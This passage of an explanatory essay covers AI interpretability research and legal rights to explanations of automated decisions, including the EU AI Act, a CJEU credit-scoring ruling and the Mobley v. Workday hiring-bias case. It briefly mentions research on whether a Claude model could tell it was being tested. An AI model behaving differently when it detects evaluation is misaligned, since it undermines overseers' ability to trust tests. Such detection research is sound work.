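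Others were less impressed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture. Jacob Hilton, who works at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, put the share of top models' inner workings that researchers understand at under 0.01%, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

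*Media Monitor* gives Hilton's percentage without saying what it is a percentage of. He probably means the share of a model's workings that anyone can fully explain, in which case he and Cammarata could both be right. He is unlikely to mean the share of neurons with a recognisable function, because the two men would then disagree by a factor of about 9,000 about something that others could check in a public model.

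Labelling a neuron is far from enough to explain an answer. The addition graph was informative because it showed how the features combined, and the model's own behaviour confirmed it. Cammarata accepts that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some readers have taken his claims too far. If he is right about the neurons, researchers could skip the replacement model, with its errors and uninterpretable corrections, and study the network directly, but they would still have to trace the connections.

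Goodfire has a large stake in the answer. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring the startup or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### The turn away from complete understanding

Nanda (2025) explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, why his team had given up on reverse-engineering whole models. The team now chooses problems connected to a concrete safety goal and measures progress on a test that stands in for that goal.

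He drew on Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell that it was being tested. Steering, in which researchers add a pattern to the model's activity to strengthen or weaken a concept, helped more than any other technique there, including more complex ones. The team's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes it a rule to try the simplest methods first, including prompting the model and reading its written reasoning, and to design something new only when those have failed.

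Nanda also doubts that the original goal is achievable. In the interview excerpted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He thinks models are too messy for researchers to understand well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want, but that partial understanding has already been useful for safety. Oliver's demand to know "exactly how and why" an AI reached its answer is close to the goal Nanda's team has stopped pursuing.

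Lindsey and colleagues described attribution graphs as a stepping stone and expected significantly different methods to follow. Anthropic's interpretability team has also been developing other methods, including the Jacobian lens, which estimates how changes in a middle layer affect the model's later output and uses this to translate the layer's activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that more reliably picks up the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning. The lens is a quicker way to see what a model is representing, but it doesn't map every connection that leads to the answer.

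Some researchers think it is too early to give up on fully understanding neural networks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field is still finding simpler and more faithful accounts of how parts of networks work, and that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what a network is really doing. A commenter under the DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to choosing research by its foreseeable use, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. That is a fair defence of basic research, but it leaves open when a company could explain a chatbot's answer to the person who received it.

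## Explainability as a legal requirement

The EU draft that Oliver called a good start did not include his own standard that people should understand "exactly how and why" an AI came up with its answers. On Last Week Tonight, he read out the draft's duties for high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring. Those duties covered data quality, transparency, human oversight, robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity, but not explainability.

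The closest thing to an explainability requirement was Article 13 of the European Commission's 2021 AI Act proposal, under which high-risk systems had to be transparent enough for "users" to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The user was the organisation running the system, so in hiring it meant the employer, not the applicant. Interpreting an output is also much easier than explaining it. A recruiter can interpret a score without knowing how the network computed it, as long as they know that 61 out of 100 means a weak match and that the scores are less reliable for people who trained abroad.

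Oliver said only that the rules would address "at least some" of the problems he had discussed, which was fair. But he had just called for explainable AI, and viewers could easily have assumed that the EU was about to require it.

### What the Act requires

The EU adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in June 2024. The final Article 13 keeps the draft's main sentence almost word for word, but now calls the organisation using the system its "deployer". The current text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, also requires the provider (the company that developed the system) to supply instructions. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output". A provider must therefore describe any explanation feature its system has, but can apparently leave that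 part out if there is none.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it automatically, interpret its output and override it. The clause on interpretation refers to the "tools and methods available", so what it requires depends on those tools, which are still limited for large networks.

Only Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it works like this:

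- **Who may ask:** anyone subject to a decision that has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree, if they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- **Which decisions:** those a deployer takes on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure.
- **What they get:** "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

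Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the list in Annex III, which includes tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. EU or national law can restrict the right to an explanation, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

The draft that Oliver praised did not contain Article 86. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out that the Commission's proposal gave no rights to the people affected by AI systems. The European Parliament added a right to an explanation to its negotiating position in June 2023, less than four months after the broadcast, and the right remained in the text that Parliament approved in March 2024.

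### Whether Article 86 already applies

The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

On its face, the delay does not cover Article 86. The Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus leaves its wording unchanged. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, also describes the deferral as limited to Chapter III. The *Article 86* page on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026 as the date the right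 takes effect.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 may have almost no practical effect until December 2027. Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Article 111(2) is a stronger obstacle, since Annex III arguably identifies the high-risk systems on its own. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the postponed duties begin, the Act applies to its "operators", which include deployers, only if its design changes significantly after that date. Every hiring tool in use in December 2026 falls into this group. Read literally, Article 111(2) therefore means that a private employer using one does not yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, and never will unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

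A court might read this exemption more narrowly. The recital explaining it is mostly about manufacturers, who would otherwise have to redesign or recertify a product already on sale. An employer can explain a decision without doing either. No ruling seems to have settled the point.

The delay also postpones Article 13 and deployers' duty to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them. Even if Article 86 applies now, an applicant may not know to ask for an explanation, and the employer may have bought the tool from a vendor with no duty under the Act to help it answer.

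### The €10 phone contract

EU data protection law already gives a stronger right in some cases. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's highest court decided what that phrase means in a case about an Austrian woman's mobile phone contract.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the judgment in case C-203/22, which requires the company to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. One suitable way might be to tell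 her how far different data would have changed the result. Giving her the algorithm alone is not enough, because she could not be expected to understand it.

The Court also held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

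This standard differs from Oliver's in kind as well as in strictness. A complete technical account of a network's calculation might satisfy Oliver's "exactly how and why" but would fail the Court's test if the customer could not understand it.

### What a rejected applicant would get

Suppose a woman applies for a job in Vienna, along with 399 other people. A neural network scores every application from 0 to 100, and a recruiter reads the top 20, the lowest of which scored 74. The woman scores 61, so nobody reads her résumé.

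If Article 86 applies, the employer has to tell her that software ranked the applications and that no person looked at hers. It must also give the main elements of the decision, perhaps that the tool compares résumés with the job description and that a two-year gap in her employment counted against her. She would then know that no human judged her unsuitable, and she could explain that she spent the two years caring for a parent.

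She may also be able to use the GDPR. The right in the Dun & Bradstreet case covers decisions made solely by automated means, and an employer might object that a recruiter made the final choice. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. That could apply here, because the score decided whether anybody read her application.

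To answer her, the employer could run her résumé through the tool again without the gap. If the score rose from 61 to 76, which is above the cut-off, the employer would know that the gap had kept her off the recruiter's list, without having to look inside the network.

She still wouldn't know why the gap lowered her score by 15 points. The network might have learned that people with gaps leave jobs sooner, or it might be using gaps as a stand-in for motherhood, which would matter a lot if she wanted to sue for discrimination. There may also be several true explanations. If adding a professional certificate would have raised her score to 75, the employer could tell her about the certificate and not mention the gap. She would have difficulty finding out that it had chosen the less embarrassing explanation.

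So she would get reasons she could contest, and perhaps the effect of one change to her résumé, but not the steps between her résumé and the decision, which are what Oliver meant by "exactly how".

### Proving bias in the United States

The lawyer in Oliver's segment who said of biased hiring software that "you just can't prove it" overstated the problem with American law. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, applicants can challenge a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group without proving that anyone intended it or showing how the software works. Federal employment law normally requires them to identify the particular practice that caused the harm. But a 1991 rule, well suited to software whose workings are opaque, lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if applicants can show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

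The basic evidence is a comparison of pass rates. If a tool passes 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women, the women's rate (12%) is 0.6 times the men's (20%). Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The employer can then defend the tool by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

Getting the numbers is the difficult part, as *Mobley v. Workday* shows. In February 2023, the month of Oliver's broadcast, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to screen applicants. He and three later plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, age, disability and sex. Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent", though not as an employment agency.

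In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join in a collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she reasoned the central issue, whether the system disadvantages older applicants, could be decided on common evidence. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she also let one plaintiff argue that screening tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave.

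The rulings so far concern which claims may go ahead and who may bring them. None of this establishes that the software is biased. Several of the rulings were on motions to dismiss. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that on such a motion, the court asks whether there would be a legal claim if everything in the complaint were true.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that the case concerns three features, built by two companies and trained on different data, which each customer switches on and configures for itself. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the collective. Mills's *AI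 Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

After nearly four years, the two sides still dispute whether the tools scored these applicants at all. That question is about records, so understanding the network would not answer it. The lawyer was right that bias is hard to prove, at least for an outsider.

Oliver was also close to right about the law on age discrimination in some places. The trade publication HR Dive notes that the federal appeals courts for the 7th and 11th Circuits have held that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Judge Lin disagreed, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused Workday an immediate appeal. An older applicant in Chicago, which is in the 7th Circuit, would have to prove intent under that law. Federal agencies are also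 less likely to help, since President Trump ordered the government in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, though private lawsuits can continue.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled Americans to specific reasons for a refusal of credit since the 1970s, though employers have no general federal duty to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. A lender can't just tell an applicant that her score was too low. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty comes from the statute rather than the guidance.

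Even this duty is modest, because under the official commentary on the rules, an American lender need not describe "how or why" a factor counted against the applicant, the two things Oliver wanted explained. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short.

### Whether explanations are the right demand

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explaining black boxes is the wrong goal for high-stakes decisions. She says an explanation produced afterwards can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether their case is in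 that 10%.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, the bail program that ProPublica tested. The reporters also approximated it with a simple statistical model in which race mattered, and inferred that race mattered in COMPAS. Rudin thinks this inference was probably a mistake, because COMPAS seems to use age in a more complicated way than their model did. The unequal error rates they found do not depend on that inference. She proposes using models people can read instead, and gives a set of three rules that uses only age, sex and number of previous offences and predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS does.

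This argument is strong for credit and much of hiring, where the useful information often fits in a table. A company that used such rules could tell people exactly how it had reached a decision, which would satisfy both Oliver and the EU's judges. A readable rule can still be unfair, and one that treats young men as likely criminals probably is, but everyone can see it and object. Her approach is much less useful for chatbots, because nobody has built a short list of rules that can hold a conversation. The AI Act does not require simple models even for high-risk uses.

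People cannot fully explain their own decisions either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pair on the far right was chosen by 40% of the shoppers, and the pair on the far left by 12%. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. A recruiter's stated reasons for rejecting someone may be no more reliable.

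That undermines "exactly how and why" as a minimum standard, since no human decision-maker could meet it. Software may still need to meet a higher standard than people do. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and a fault in a widely used tool can affect far more people than one recruiter's prejudice. Software is also easier to test, because an employer can run the same résumé through a tool again with one line changed, while a recruiter can't forget the first version and decide afresh.

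Testing outcomes may be a better way to catch bias than explaining decisions one at a time. The woman in Vienna could receive an accurate explanation about her employment gap and never learn that the tool rejects women with gaps more often than men with gaps. Only a comparison across many applicants would reveal that. The employer would need to know which group each applicant belongs to, and the GDPR restricts the use of data such as ethnicity and health. Since the Digital Omnibus loosened this restriction in July 2026, deployers may use such data, under strict conditions, where they need it to detect and correct bias, but the new provision does not require them to test for bias.

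New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, and Mills puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation. An audit can show that a tool passes too few women, but a woman the tool rejected would still need an explanation of her own result to know whether the bias kept her from getting an interview.
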